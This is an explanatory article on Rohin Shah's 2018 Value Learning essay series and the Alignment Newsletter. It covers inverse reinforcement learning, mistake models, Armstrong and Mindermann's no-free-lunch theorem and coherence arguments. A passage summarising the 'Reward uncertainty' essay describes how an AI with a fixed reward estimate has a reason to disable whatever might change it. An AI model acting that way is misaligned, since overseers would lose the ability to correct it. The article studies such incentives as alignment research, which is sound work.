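# The influence of the 2018 value learning essay series on later AI alignment research

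## What did the 2018 series argue, and why was it written?

Value learning is the project of having an AI system learn what people want from data, instead of having engineers write it down by hand. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Between the autumn of 2018 and 3 February 2019, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, edited and published *Value Learning*, a series of eighteen essays, on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment. He wrote thirteen and reposted five by other people. The series' main conclusion is that researchers should probably not try to infer a complete account of human values from behaviour and give it to a powerful AI system to maximise.

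### Goals, mistakes and inverse reinforcement learning

Alignment researchers often describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome or every whole history of the world. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The counterpart in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, is the reward function, which scores states or actions step by step. The system learns to maximise the total. Shah treated the two functions as interchangeable for his purposes, provided that either may depend on history.

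In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one of the reposted essays, by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, gives the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, with a penalty of one unit of tedium, or wait, with no penalty. Finishing earns her a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. The observer knows everything except R, which measures how much she cares about the paper. Alice puts it off until the last possible day.

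A perfectly rational Alice would never do this. If the paper is worth the tedium she should work on day one, since delay only loses her something, and if it isn't she should never work at all. IRL algorithms therefore usually assume something softer than perfect rationality. A common choice is to treat people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value:

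P(a) ∝ exp(β · Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the value of option a, and β sets how reliably the person picks higher-value options. With β = 1, a person choosing between two options picks the better one about 73% of the time if it is worth one unit more, and about 88% of the time if it is worth two units more. With β = 0, the person chooses at random. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* lists this model among the three most common behavioural models in the field, and describes the real relationship between people's preferences and behaviour as much more complex than any of them.

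The observer then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each possible R by the probability of each choice that Alice made, given that R:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(choice on day 1 | R) × P(choice on day 2 | R) × …

Steinhardt and Evans ran two versions of the calculation. The first assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it gave a very high probability that she did not care about the paper. When she finished the paper on the last day, the estimate of R swung back to roughly where it had started, because the only remaining explanation was that her choices had been mostly noise. The second version also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a bias that gives too much weight to the near term, so that working tomorrow keeps looking better than working today. It never gave a high probability that Alice did not care. Both versions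 used the same nine days of data and differed only in their assumption about how her behaviour departs from her goals. Shah calls such an assumption a mistake model.

### The essays and their authors

The series has three parts. The first, on ambitious value learning, has six essays and ended on 11 November 2018 with Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning*. Four essays on goals and utility functions followed. The last part, on narrow value learning, has eight essays and ran from 10 January 2019 to the conclusion on 3 February.

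Four of the six essays in the first part were reposts: Paul Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Stuart Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Steinhardt's essay on unobserved variables, and the one by Steinhardt and Evans. Armstrong had posted his in October 2017. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate a point about polling with voters moving between Clinton and Trump, which suggests they wrote their essay around the 2016 US election. The fifth repost, Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, is in the third part, and Shah took the terms "ambitious" and "narrow" from it.

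Shah's contribution to the first part was mostly to select and order the reposts and to write a short note above each one tying it to the argument. In his preface, he promised to gather the best public writing on the subject and connect it with a narrative. He wrote the second part and most of the third himself.

### The case against ambitious value learning

Shah set out the argument he was attacking step by step. People cannot exploit an agent much more intelligent than they are, because the agent would find and repair any weakness first. An agent that nobody can exploit must look as if it maximises expected utility. Even a slightly wrong utility function can lead to catastrophe once a powerful system maximises it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target when somebody optimises for the measure. Human values are so complicated that nobody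 is likely to write down the right function. If all that holds, the builders of a superintelligent system can influence only its utility function, and they have to get it right.

Ambitious value learning is the natural response. Machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in a vast space, so perhaps it can find the utility function from human behaviour. Shah's opening essay, *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), assumes infinite computing power and unlimited data, including how people would behave in arbitrary simulated worlds with fake memories of their lives so far. These assumptions set aside practical problems, such as a system acting on its estimate of the utility function before that estimate has settled. They also mean that more computing power or data would not solve any problem that remains.

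Christiano had described a problem that would remain even if researchers had unlimited computation and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. They would still have to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem and judged it wide open. The table predicts the person perfectly, but using it only to imitate her would reproduce her mistakes, so a copy of Alice would also leave the paper until day nine. To do better on her behalf, an AI system has to know which parts of her behavior to keep and which to discard. That requires a model of her mistakes, which Christiano called "the main affair".

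Shah argued against settling for systems that copy humans, because if safe methods only match human performance, developers will probably use unsafe ones that exceed it. Christiano thought goal inference was promising as a research programme and workable in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He doubted that the approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

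Armstrong argued that a person's mistakes and goals cannot be learned together without further assumptions. He split a person into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. Many different pairs produce exactly the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation cannot tell them apart. Alice could be a procrastinator who cares about her paper, a perfectly rational person who likes finishing on the last day, or, absurdly, someone who wants the opposite of everything she gets and is perfectly bad at pursuing it.

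Armstrong's example is a machine that can press two buttons, with a third that only an outsider can press. The machine presses its first button until the outsider presses the third, then presses its second, and switches back when the outsider presses again. Anyone can read the entire program, but nothing in it shows whether the outsider is coercing the machine, freeing it from a constraint or changing what it enjoys. Armstrong added a theorem that preferring simpler explanations does not resolve this kind of ambiguity.

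Yet people infer one another's goals all the time, and Shah was not sure why they do it so well. He guessed that they are born with expectations about how behaviour relates to desire, and a commenter suggested that they simulate each other using very similar brains. If either is right, Armstrong's argument still allows a solution in which researchers find those expectations and build them into AI systems.

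Shah took up that proposal in his note to Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. Engineers could write down a particular model of human biases and improve it as they found failures. The problem is misspecification, an error in the assumed model that the data do not correct. The data reveal an error when an algorithm mispredicts Alice's next action, but not when it predicts her actions well and gets her values wrong, because nobody observes her values. Steinhardt and Evans imagined someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her plan but has some detail of it slightly wrong may well score lower, and ordinary training would then favour the model that is wrong about her values.

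Steinhardt and Evans's most awkward case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts what he does across a wide range of imagined circumstances. People who know something about addiction would still hesitate to conclude that he values it, and would not want an AI assistant to offer him cigarettes. They are drawing on insight into human beings that is hard to write down as a formal assumption, and more data about Bob's choices would not replace it. These toy examples show that inferring values from behavior can fail badly, but not how far off it would be for real people and a reasonably good model. Steinhardt and Evans still called IRL a promising route.

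The last step concerns situations that no human has yet faced. A utility function for a very capable system has to rank outcomes in such situations, and in *What is narrow value learning?* Shah pointed out that people haven't even developed the criteria they would use to judge them. Without continuing human correction, the system extrapolates in some strange direction that may not match what people would have wanted. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on the forum, raised a related worry in a comment on the opening essay. He suggested that a person given different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so watching people in many simulated lives would not yield one consistent utility function. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has good reason to think that no method will find a true human utility function, and that he did not plan to address the issue in the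 series.

### Does intelligence imply goals?

If builders could influence only the utility function, these difficulties would be close to fatal. Shah challenged that premise in the second part of the series. The premise rests on coherence theorems, which show that an agent whose choices violate certain rules can be led into sure losses. For example, someone who will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and another to swap the cherry for a banana will have a banana again and lose three cents each time round. The best-known of these theorems, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent whose preferences between gambles obey a few axioms acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function.

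Shah objected that knowing an agent maximises expected utility tells us almost nothing about what it will do. For any behaviour, we can define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the agent would take action a after history h (everything that has happened so far), and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets the highest possible score at every step, so it maximises U perfectly. Even a robot that twitches at random maximises such a function, and it would not seize resources in order to twitch. Expected utility maximisation in this broad sense therefore excludes no behaviour. Shah said that the construction was not new, and later found most of the technical content in an older philosophical work on decision theory. A researcher who had co-written a paper with the same construction suggested a small fix, in which the agent's score drops to zero permanently after its first deviation, because otherwise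 it might deviate once to collect more later. Shah replied that he had assumed a process that never ends, for which either version works.

He thought people would probably build goal-directed AI systems, because such systems are useful, and he agreed that a system which explicitly maximised a simple utility function would raise all the classic concerns. But he argued that the danger comes from people's choice to build such systems, not from a mathematical law that forces every intelligent system to pursue a goal. People could therefore try building something else. Under such a law, their only remedy would be to choose the goal well.

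Critics have contested the argument's relevance more than its logic. One reviewer on the forum held that nobody serious had claimed what Shah refuted, and that the real claim was only that expected utility is the right way to model an agent if it is goal-directed. Shah responded that readers were coming away with the stronger claim, whether or not anyone had intended it. A later commenter argued that training would weed out odd preferences over whole histories, such as a taste for trading in circles, because training rewards outcomes. That is a fair reason to expect goal-directed systems, but it relies on an extra premise about training, which is what Shah had asked for. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) argued directly against him. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) takes an intermediate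 position, concluding that the arguments suggest some pressure towards coherence but do not imply that advanced AI must be coherent or goal-directed. Such pressure may still be enough to worry about, though it is much weaker than a theorem.

Without that premise, Shah could list other designs in his conclusion. Builders might aim for corrigible systems, which try to do what people want and let people correct or shut them down. This aim is close to what others call intent alignment. Builders might also design systems that learn human norms and follow them while carrying out a task. They might build a collection of AI services that keep one another in check, along the lines of Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services*. Or they might build larger systems with components that learn what people want in particular domains. Human behaviour can also be changed, since an organisation can train people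 to supervise an AI system better. Shah suggested these directions without showing that any of them would succeed.

### Distinctions that later work could use

The contrast between ambitious and narrow value learning is the series' idea that is easiest to use in other work, but Christiano and Shah defined narrow value learning differently. For Christiano, it meant learning people's subgoals and instrumental values, the things they want for the sake of something else. Shah defined it by results: a narrow method produces the behaviour people want in some limited domain, and nobody expects it to generalise to novel circumstances. A program that imitates a driver counts as narrow value learning on Shah's definition but not on Christiano's, because it represents no values. When a reader pointed this out, Shah said he had deliberately used the term in both senses because he thought they described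 the same thing. He reasoned that a sufficiently good imitator would have to learn people's instrumental goals anyway.

Shah noted that a system trained with a narrow method can still surpass its human supervisors by learning from their preferences between behaviours, because people can often judge a performance they could not give. He ranked narrow methods by how wide a domain they cover, from guessing what food someone likes to helping with their life goals. The boundary between narrow and ambitious value learning is one of degree. Shah admitted, with some annoyance at his own definitions, that the broadest narrow methods amount to ambitious value learning plus a way of carrying it out.

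Shah wanted the mistake model to be a general tool. Every AI system that learns from people must assume something about how to interpret what they do or say, so he proposed asking what any alignment scheme assumes. He applied this question in an exchange with Dai, who had suggested that an AI first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learn the values only from lives of that kind. Shah read this as a mistake model too: people may be wrong in anything they do, but not in what they say about how they want their lives to go. Dai found this reading "a bit of a stretch", since he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go as well. Shah agreed that the assumption was wrong but thought the result might still be good enough, so the exchange identified a weakness in the proposal without settling whether it was fatal.

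The third idea is that any system meant to produce good outcomes over the long term needs continuing feedback. Shah argued that it must keep using data about humans, or about something that shares their values, to stay on target. Ambitious value learning does not clearly meet this condition, because in its pure form it learns the function and then maximises it. Proposals to confine an AI system or limit its impact do not clearly meet it either. In his view, they aim to avoid catastrophe and leave good outcomes for later.

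### How firmly Shah held all this

He labelled the strong claims in his conclusion as impressions, not beliefs, meaning that they described how things looked to him before he accounted for other people's disagreement. He guessed that many researchers disagreed. In the preface, he called the obstacles to the obvious form of ambitious value learning "potentially insurmountable", but added that a different formulation or some built-in assumptions might overcome them.

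*Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists ways the project might still succeed. Researchers could accept an imperfect mistake model and hope that it is close enough. They could look at the internal structure of human planning, or build in the kind of assumptions people seem to use, such as that regret signals a mistake. They could require that inferences from speech and from action mostly agree, an idea Shah was optimistic about. Or they could limit the damage from a wrong utility function by optimising it less strongly. A quantilizer, for example, ranks the actions in some distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent instead of taking the best.

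Many researchers have an AI system keep a probability distribution over utility functions instead of a single guess. Shah ruled this out as a remedy because, once the system has learned all it can from the data, it averages over the remaining uncertainty and maximises the average, which is again a single utility function with the same problems. He said that uncertainty may help for other reasons, and that most researchers did not regard it as a solution to this problem.

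### Why he wrote it

The stated aim in the preface was to make scattered ideas easier to find and discuss. Years later, in a forum discussion about how well old alignment arguments had aged, Shah said he wrote the series mainly because he thought LessWrong, the discussion site closely linked to the Alignment Forum, was "way too anchored on the 'construct a utility function' framing". He had come into AI safety in late 2017 having read almost nothing in the field, and had thought the problem was to construct a utility function for an AI system to optimise. In hindsight he called that view clearly wrong, and the series came largely from his move away from it.

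The two accounts are broadly compatible, since collecting other people's doubts about an idea is a reasonable way to weaken a community's attachment to it. But the later account is a recollection, and Shah warned that he was making his thinking sound tidier than it had been. He continued for a while with projects motivated by the older view, partly because he needed a thesis. He also changed his mind about a question relevant to the second part. When he wrote the series, he doubted that deep reinforcement learning alone would lead to very general AI. He later thought this more likely, and so also thought it more likely that powerful systems will be goal-directed.

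His position gave the essays a good chance of finding readers. The biography printed with his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?* says he was a student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), known for its work on learning human preferences, and wrote a popular weekly newsletter on alignment. Anca Dragan mentions in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her Berkeley students' work, that he now runs AGI safety and alignment, which he does at Google DeepMind.

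### What counts as influence

Citations are the easiest sign of influence to check. The opening essay's page lists several dozen later posts and comments that link to it, the most recent from May 2024. Many are issues of Shah's own newsletter or later essays in the series, so the list's length overstates the essay's reach. Citations of Armstrong's or Christiano's arguments are even weaker evidence of the series' influence, because both arguments were circulating before Shah reposted them.

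Borrowed vocabulary can show influence even without a citation, but some terms are better evidence than others. Christiano used "ambitious" and "narrow" before Shah did, so a later author could have taken them from either. But Christiano wrote "error model", so an author who uses "mistake model" in the same sense is more likely to have got it from Shah.

The LessWrong moderator who promoted the concluding essay to the site's curated list wrote that the series had changed their thinking about the whole topic "quite a bit", though they did not agree with all of it. Such testimony is the most direct evidence of an effect on a particular person, but it is rare and depends on memory.

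Dates are mostly useful for ruling out influence. Christiano has said that by 2015 he no longer thought the search for a utility function that is safe to optimise had much direct relevance. He therefore held Shah's main conclusion three years before Shah published it, and the series did not influence whatever followed from Christiano's own work in those years, even if the two are very similar.

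## How did a weekly newsletter spread the series' view of the field?

Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018) was about six months old when he began publishing the series. The newsletter grew out of a CHAI seminar where someone suggested that the researchers take turns finding and sharing new papers. Shah already collected and summarised papers for his own use, so he offered to do it for everyone. He sent issues within CHAI for nearly two months, then sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test recipient. By the second issue, after an announcement, the newsletter had 141 subscribers.

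### How the newsletter worked

Each issue grouped new papers and forum posts by category, with the most important at the top as highlights. Many entries followed a summary of the work with a separate paragraph labelled "Rohin's opinion", or with the name of another contributor, so readers could distinguish a paper's claims from the summariser's view of it. Shah thought these opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature, because researchers usually believe their own papers matter, and an outsider can judge how much they do. He deliberately left strong criticism out of the public newsletter and voiced it elsewhere, such as on the Alignment Forum or in the version that only CHAI received.

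The summaries also went into a public spreadsheet, which readers could search or browse by category. Shah told readers to think of him as the person who maintained the spreadsheet and happened to email the changes every week. He used it himself a couple of times a week, often to recall what he had thought of a paper.

Each issue took 15 to 20 hours of work, and Shah did most of it. The researchers Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks began contributing summaries in autumn 2018. A year later the newsletter had eight active summarisers, who could all choose to be paid, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). By April 2021 more than half of the contributors had stopped, and Shah was still writing most of the newsletter.

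In April 2019 the newsletter had 889 subscribers. Just over 50% typically opened an issue, and 10 to 15% clicked on a link. Two years later it had 2,443 subscribers, an open rate of about 39% and a click rate of about 4%. So the number of people opening an issue roughly doubled, from about 450 to 950, while the number following a link stayed at around 100. Meanwhile, Shah had moved from summaries that helped people decide whether to read a paper towards longer ones that explained its main ideas. For most people who opened an issue, his summary of a paper was probably the only account of it they read that week.

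The *Alignment Newsletter* had over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to its page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Regular issues had stopped by then. A long gap followed issue 171, and Shah titled the next issue "Sorry for the long hiatus!" The last issue in the archive is 173, about DeepMind's language models. The audio edition, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, ends with the same issue, on 21 July 2022.

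### What subscribers read about the series

The Alignment Forum launched in autumn 2018 with Shah's series and two others. Christiano's was on iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's was on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter #31* (2018) went to about 690 subscribers on 5 November. In it he wrote that he would probably have highlighted every essay in all three series, so he instead gave each series its own category and told readers to treat everything in it as a highlight. Shah therefore featured value learning prominently, but he gave equal prominence to embedded agency, the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the thinking he was arguing against was based.

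Issue 31 covered the preface and the first three essays. Shah advised people to skip the preface unless they meant to read the essays in full. He then condensed the case against ambitious value learning into three paragraphs, including the algebra of Armstrong's argument. If p is a person's planner, R her reward function and π her behaviour in every situation, all that an observer can check is that

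p(R) = π

A reversed planner, −p, flips the sign of any reward function before using it. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair fits the behaviour just as well. So does a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. This becomes a problem when an AI system discards the planner and maximises the reward alone. It would work against the person if given −R, and would have no reason to prefer any action if given zero.

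Shah attached an opinion to each of the four embedded agency essays in that issue, but to none of the value learning essays. This is understandable, since he had written or chosen all the value learning essays. But subscribers therefore got his view of the field without the outside assessment that he considered the newsletter's main attraction. In April 2019 he wrote that he worried about the lack of a fresh perspective on his own posts and had no easy solution.

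The essays resumed in January 2019, and one issue that month summarised the end of the second part, on whether people will build goal-directed systems. Shah listed five reasons to expect it, with his reaction to each:

- Humans have goals and will want AI systems that help achieve them. He somewhat agreed, but thought this showed only that a human and an AI system together should be goal-directed.
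- Goal-directed systems can outperform humans. He mostly agreed, but thought that other designs might too.
- Present reinforcement learning systems are goal-directed. He replied that this is true of the mathematics, but in practice they learn from experience and do not plan far ahead.
- Existing intelligent creatures are goal-directed. He took this as a good reason not to build AI by evolution.
- Goal-directed systems are easier to predict. He disagreed, since the prediction might be that they would cause a catastrophe.

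The same issue opened with Drexler's report on AI services, one of the alternatives that the series' conclusion would list. Shah wrote that the report had long informed his views and that he broadly agreed with it.

Issue 42, *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, followed on 22 January and covered two essays on what else builders might do. The first, *Reward uncertainty*, describes a system that keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and expects to learn more from a person. A system with one fixed estimate of the reward has a reason to disable whatever might change that estimate, whereas an uncertain system can use human feedback to learn about its goal. It can also infer from an attempt to shut it down that it was probably doing something very bad and should at least stop doing that. Shah added that all this assumes the true reward function is among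 those the system considers, which will probably not hold in practice. The second essay, *Following human norms*, proposes that AI systems learn mainly what not to do, as people do when they join a group. The proposal's weakness is that powerful AI would change the world quickly, and a system that only follows existing norms may not know what to do when new ones are needed.

By this time Shah was citing issue 31 as a standard reference. In discussing an essay by Christiano on designing rewards, he judged its objections to imitation and IRL stronger than "the arguments against ambitious value learning (AN #31)", with a link to the earlier issue. A new subscriber would have seen those arguments treated as common knowledge in the field. The page of the opening essay, *What is ambitious value learning?*, lists nine issues that link to it: 31, 33, 41 and 42 during the series, and 55, 59, 60, 95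 and 131 after it, the last dated 31 December 2020.

Shah gave practical research on learning from people its own category. In issue 31, he listed four machine learning papers, including one on inverse reinforcement learning for video games, under "Learning human intent". This fits the series' conclusion, which did not rule out narrow methods, but the category name is weak evidence because he needed to put the papers under some heading anyway.

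Shah did not return to his thesis at every opportunity. A highlight of issue 42 was an experiment by Rohan Choudhury, Gokul Swamy and colleagues, in which a robot car had to drive alongside a human. One version assumed that the human was approximately pursuing an unknown reward, and inferred that reward. Another trained a neural network to predict the human's actions directly. The first needed less data and performed better when conditions changed, but the second performed better once it had enough data, and far better when the assumption about the human was badly wrong. The result bears closely on the series' warnings about mistake models, but Shah used his opinion paragraph to discuss whether future AI systems will consist of separate modules.

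### A map of the field

On 28 January 2020 Shah posted the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a survey that began from about 500 articles and linked to more than 300. It leaves out the names of authors and organisations, and Shah encouraged readers to use this as a chance to judge the arguments on their merits. He ordered the topics to bring out the connections between them and warned that the order did not reflect their importance.

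The topics in Shah's survey are connected so that they form an argument. He starts with the claim that a powerful AI system must maximise a utility function, which he says is true only in a vacuous sense. After a part on agency, he introduces value learning through the difficulties that the series had raised, from Armstrong's argument to misspecified mistake models. He then gives reasons for optimism and moves on to robustness, which means that a system should not fail badly in unfamiliar situations. Robustness against every possible mistake is an unrealistic demand, he writes, since humans don't achieve it either, and it would be enough if the system were always trying to do what people want. He recommends this aim, called intent alignment, partly because it avoids many of the pitfalls of designing the right utility function. The last step is oversight. Testers who look for situations where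 a system stops being corrigible should be more capable than the system, so Shah turns to methods that might scale beyond human ability, such as iterated amplification and debate between AI systems.

The survey joins Shah's case against one programme to a constructive programme that other people had developed. Readers of the series would recognise the first half, though Shah moved the objection about goal-directedness from second place to first, where it weakens the case for utility functions before the reader learns how hard they are to infer. The series' conclusion had presented corrigibility as one option among several. In the survey, the discussion of robustness leads to it as the aim, and the methods for reaching it come largely from Christiano's series and related work. The survey reduces norm-following to a clause.

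He was also less critical of value learning than in 2018. In issue 31 he had reported that a preference for simple explanations "barely helps" with Armstrong's problem. In the survey he noted that nobody had proved that simplicity fails, and that the expectations humans bring to the task do help. He also covered Armstrong's plan for building an adequate utility function from people's partial preferences, and Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which proposes AI systems that remain uncertain about what people want. He presented his disagreements as his own opinions, including his view that researchers need not solve the core problems of Armstrong's plan before powerful AI arrives.

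An EA Forum user shared the survey under the title *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review* and recommended it as a good account of what had happened in the field over those two years. Readers who expected a neutral summary also absorbed Shah's way of organizing the subject. Shah had said that this organization was his own, but the EA Forum post reproduced only the short version in full, and that version does not include the warning.

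### Podcasts and a talk

Shah also presented this material on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), released on 18 December while the series was still running, he and the host, Lucas Perry, discussed what complicates IRL and how people should approach alignment given those complications.

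A few months later Shah returned for a two-part overview of the field. In the institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, he went through it by organisation and approach, and described it differently from the survey. He recommended the value learning series as a more eloquent account of how to get AI systems to do what people want. Near the end, Perry asked about ambitious value learning. Shah associated it mainly with Armstrong and said that it would capture the main difficulties if anyone could make it work. He did not give the case against it at that point, though he went on to say that corrigibility excited him most.

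He did offer listeners an argument against relying on reward functions that is easier to follow than Armstrong's theorem. He said a reward function is a "pretty terrible" user interface for telling a machine what people want. It is better than writing a program by hand, which nobody can do for a task such as recognising images. But whoever writes a reward function implicitly claims to know the best behaviour in every possible environment. Comparing examples of behaviour, or giving demonstrations, is less demanding. This argument supports the practical side of the series, and people can accept it without believing that ambitious value learning is hopeless.

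The reading list for *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)* puts the series first and includes the newsletter's database. After the survey appeared, Shah recorded *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* with Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher. Its later segments follow nearly the same order as the survey, from universality through impact regularisation and causal models to forecasting. Shah also reviewed two years of conceptual work in a conference talk on recent developments in AI alignment. The talk's introduction describes him as working on ways to specify good behaviour other than reward functions.

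### Did readers change their minds?

In April 2019 Shah considered the danger that he might be too persuasive and described the risk of an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it and then count one another's agreement as evidence. If ten researchers take an idea from the same newsletter, their agreement may look like ten independent judgements when it is only one. Shah believed nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so the risk was real in principle.

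He was not very worried, for three reasons. First, the newsletter contained so much that an idea was unlikely to spread through it unless it was a large one he repeated often. Second, the most salient of those large ideas was his general opposition to what he called the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm, but that paradigm still seemed quite prevalent among researchers. He named it after the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings had made the superintelligent utility maximiser the standard picture of AI risk. Third, he would have been very surprised if established researchers accepted a big idea solely because others believed it, though he allowed that they might give others' belief too much weight.

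The second reason was weak when he gave it, because the series had ended only two months earlier. It looks better in hindsight, because Yudkowsky's side of the argument was evidently still being defended in late 2021, when he and Ngo debated at length. Shah, who took part in the follow-up discussion, summarized the debate in the newsletter.

A newsletter can also shape a field through what it leaves out. Shah admitted that he often passed over good work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents associated with MIRI, because he found it hard to understand. Decision theory, a central topic of that work, gets one sentence in the short version of the 2020 survey, where he says he hasn't followed it much. By 2021 he was openly choosing articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. He called the result a newsletter about his views and warned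 that other researchers would pick quite a different set. These omissions all favoured the series' side of the argument, and subscribers could not have noticed them from the summaries alone.

He also recalled that his views had seemed to change wildly every couple of months until about the time of the first retrospective, and that they settled soon afterwards. He wrote the series while they were still changing, and the newsletter kept referring readers back to it for almost two more years.

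There is less evidence that the newsletter changed what people thought. Apart from one colleague at CHAI, Shah received a comment on its content about once every three or four weeks. The archive shows no comments under issues 31, 32 and 33, six under issue 41 and one under issue 42. Issue 80, on why AI risk might be solved without extra help from people focused on the long-term future, drew 95, so readers did comment when a subject provoked them. The lack of comments on other issues is hard to interpret. One reader pointed out that most subscribers read by email and would never see a comment, and that because Shah avoided harsh verdicts, little needed urgent correction. Shah's best guess was that he told people things they had not known but agreed with once they heard them. If so, the newsletter reinforced views its readers were already inclined to hold.

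It is also unclear who the readers were. Shah estimated that even if most researchers in the field subscribed, they would account for only 100 to 200 of the 889 subscribers. He looked up 25 random subscribers and could identify four as part of the community concerned with existential risk and two as AI researchers sympathetic to it. Six were researchers with no publicly visible interest in the subject, and five others were hard to find. He surveyed readers in 2019, but in 2021 he wrote that he was as uncertain about the newsletter's impact as before.

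The clearest testimony comes from a reader who told Shah that without the newsletter they did not know how they would find all the relevant new work. This shows that the reader relied on Shah to select papers, which matters for the cascade question, but not that they agreed with his opinions. The series' framing did reach some people quickly through the essays themselves. Ten days after the last essay, a Cambridge reading group met to discuss the first part, which they read from a link to LessWrong. Garriga Alonso (2019) announced the meeting in *Ambitious Value Learning* and called ambitious value learning the "traditional" AI safety research agenda.

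## What has been proved about recovering goals from behaviour?

In November 2018, Shah sent his subscribers algebra based on a theorem that was almost a year old. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) had formalised the argument of Armstrong's forum posts in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Other researchers have since worked out which reward functions remain possible when the observer knows how a person makes decisions, and what happens when the observer is wrong about that. Their results are less uniformly discouraging than the series was.

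### The no-free-lunch theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann gave their observer every advantage. He knows the environment, including what each action leads to. He also knows the person's policy π, which gives her action in every state, so he can predict her perfectly and would learn nothing by watching her for longer. What he lacks is her reward function R, which gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and her planner p, which maps any reward function to a policy and so contains all of her good sense and all of her biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if

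p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. Their proof, which they call trivial, is to let p return π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. The name "no free lunch" comes from a family of theorems in optimisation and machine learning, according to which no method beats the others without assumptions about the problem.

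Suppose that Alice, the procrastinator from the series, has a single choice between working and waiting, and she waits. Here are three explanations:

| Alice is... | Reward for working | Reward for waiting | Her planner | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rational | 0 | 1 | picks the higher reward | wait |
| anti-rational | 0 | −1 | picks the lower reward | wait |
| indifferent | 0 | 0 | waits whatever the rewards are | wait |

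The explanations predict the same behaviour from Alice but imply different choices for an AI assistant managing her schedule. She loses one unit if the assistant makes her work and she is rational, or if it lets her wait and she is anti-rational. If the assistant tosses a coin, she loses half a unit on average in either case. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann used a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards, which implies that for any policy an agent adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

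Most people would give a fourth explanation, that Alice would rather work but gives too much weight to the immediate tedium. It fits her behaviour exactly as well as the other three.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that an observer cannot dismiss an anti-rational Alice as contrived by choosing the simplest explanation, which is how researchers usually get around no-free-lunch theorems. They measured an object's complexity, K, by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, the most general formal version of Occam's razor they knew of.

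Start with the true pair, whatever it is. A program that outputs this pair needs only one more instruction, applying the planner to the reward function, to output Alice's policy. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the true pair. But a short wrapper around the policy also produces the indifferent explanation, with a planner that always returns π and a reward of zero everywhere. Another short wrapper produces a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever Alice does and 0 for anything else. Shah used much the same device to give his twitching robot a utility function. Reversing the signs of both parts gives an anti-rational version. For each of these degenerate pairs, then,

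K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a little ≤ K(true pair) + a little more

However simple the true pair is, the degenerate pairs are about as simple or simpler. The sign reversal also works on the true pair. Adding two minus signs to a program for "Alice wants to finish her paper, and has these biases" turns it into a program for the opposite desire and the opposite biases, so the observer cannot use simplicity to choose between the two.

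All this assumes a reasonable programming language. Anyone can invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of characters, and no generally accepted definition of "reasonable" excludes such languages. Armstrong and Mindermann required only that the language can express a few basic operations briefly, such as negation and picking the largest of several numbers, which ordinary programming languages can do.

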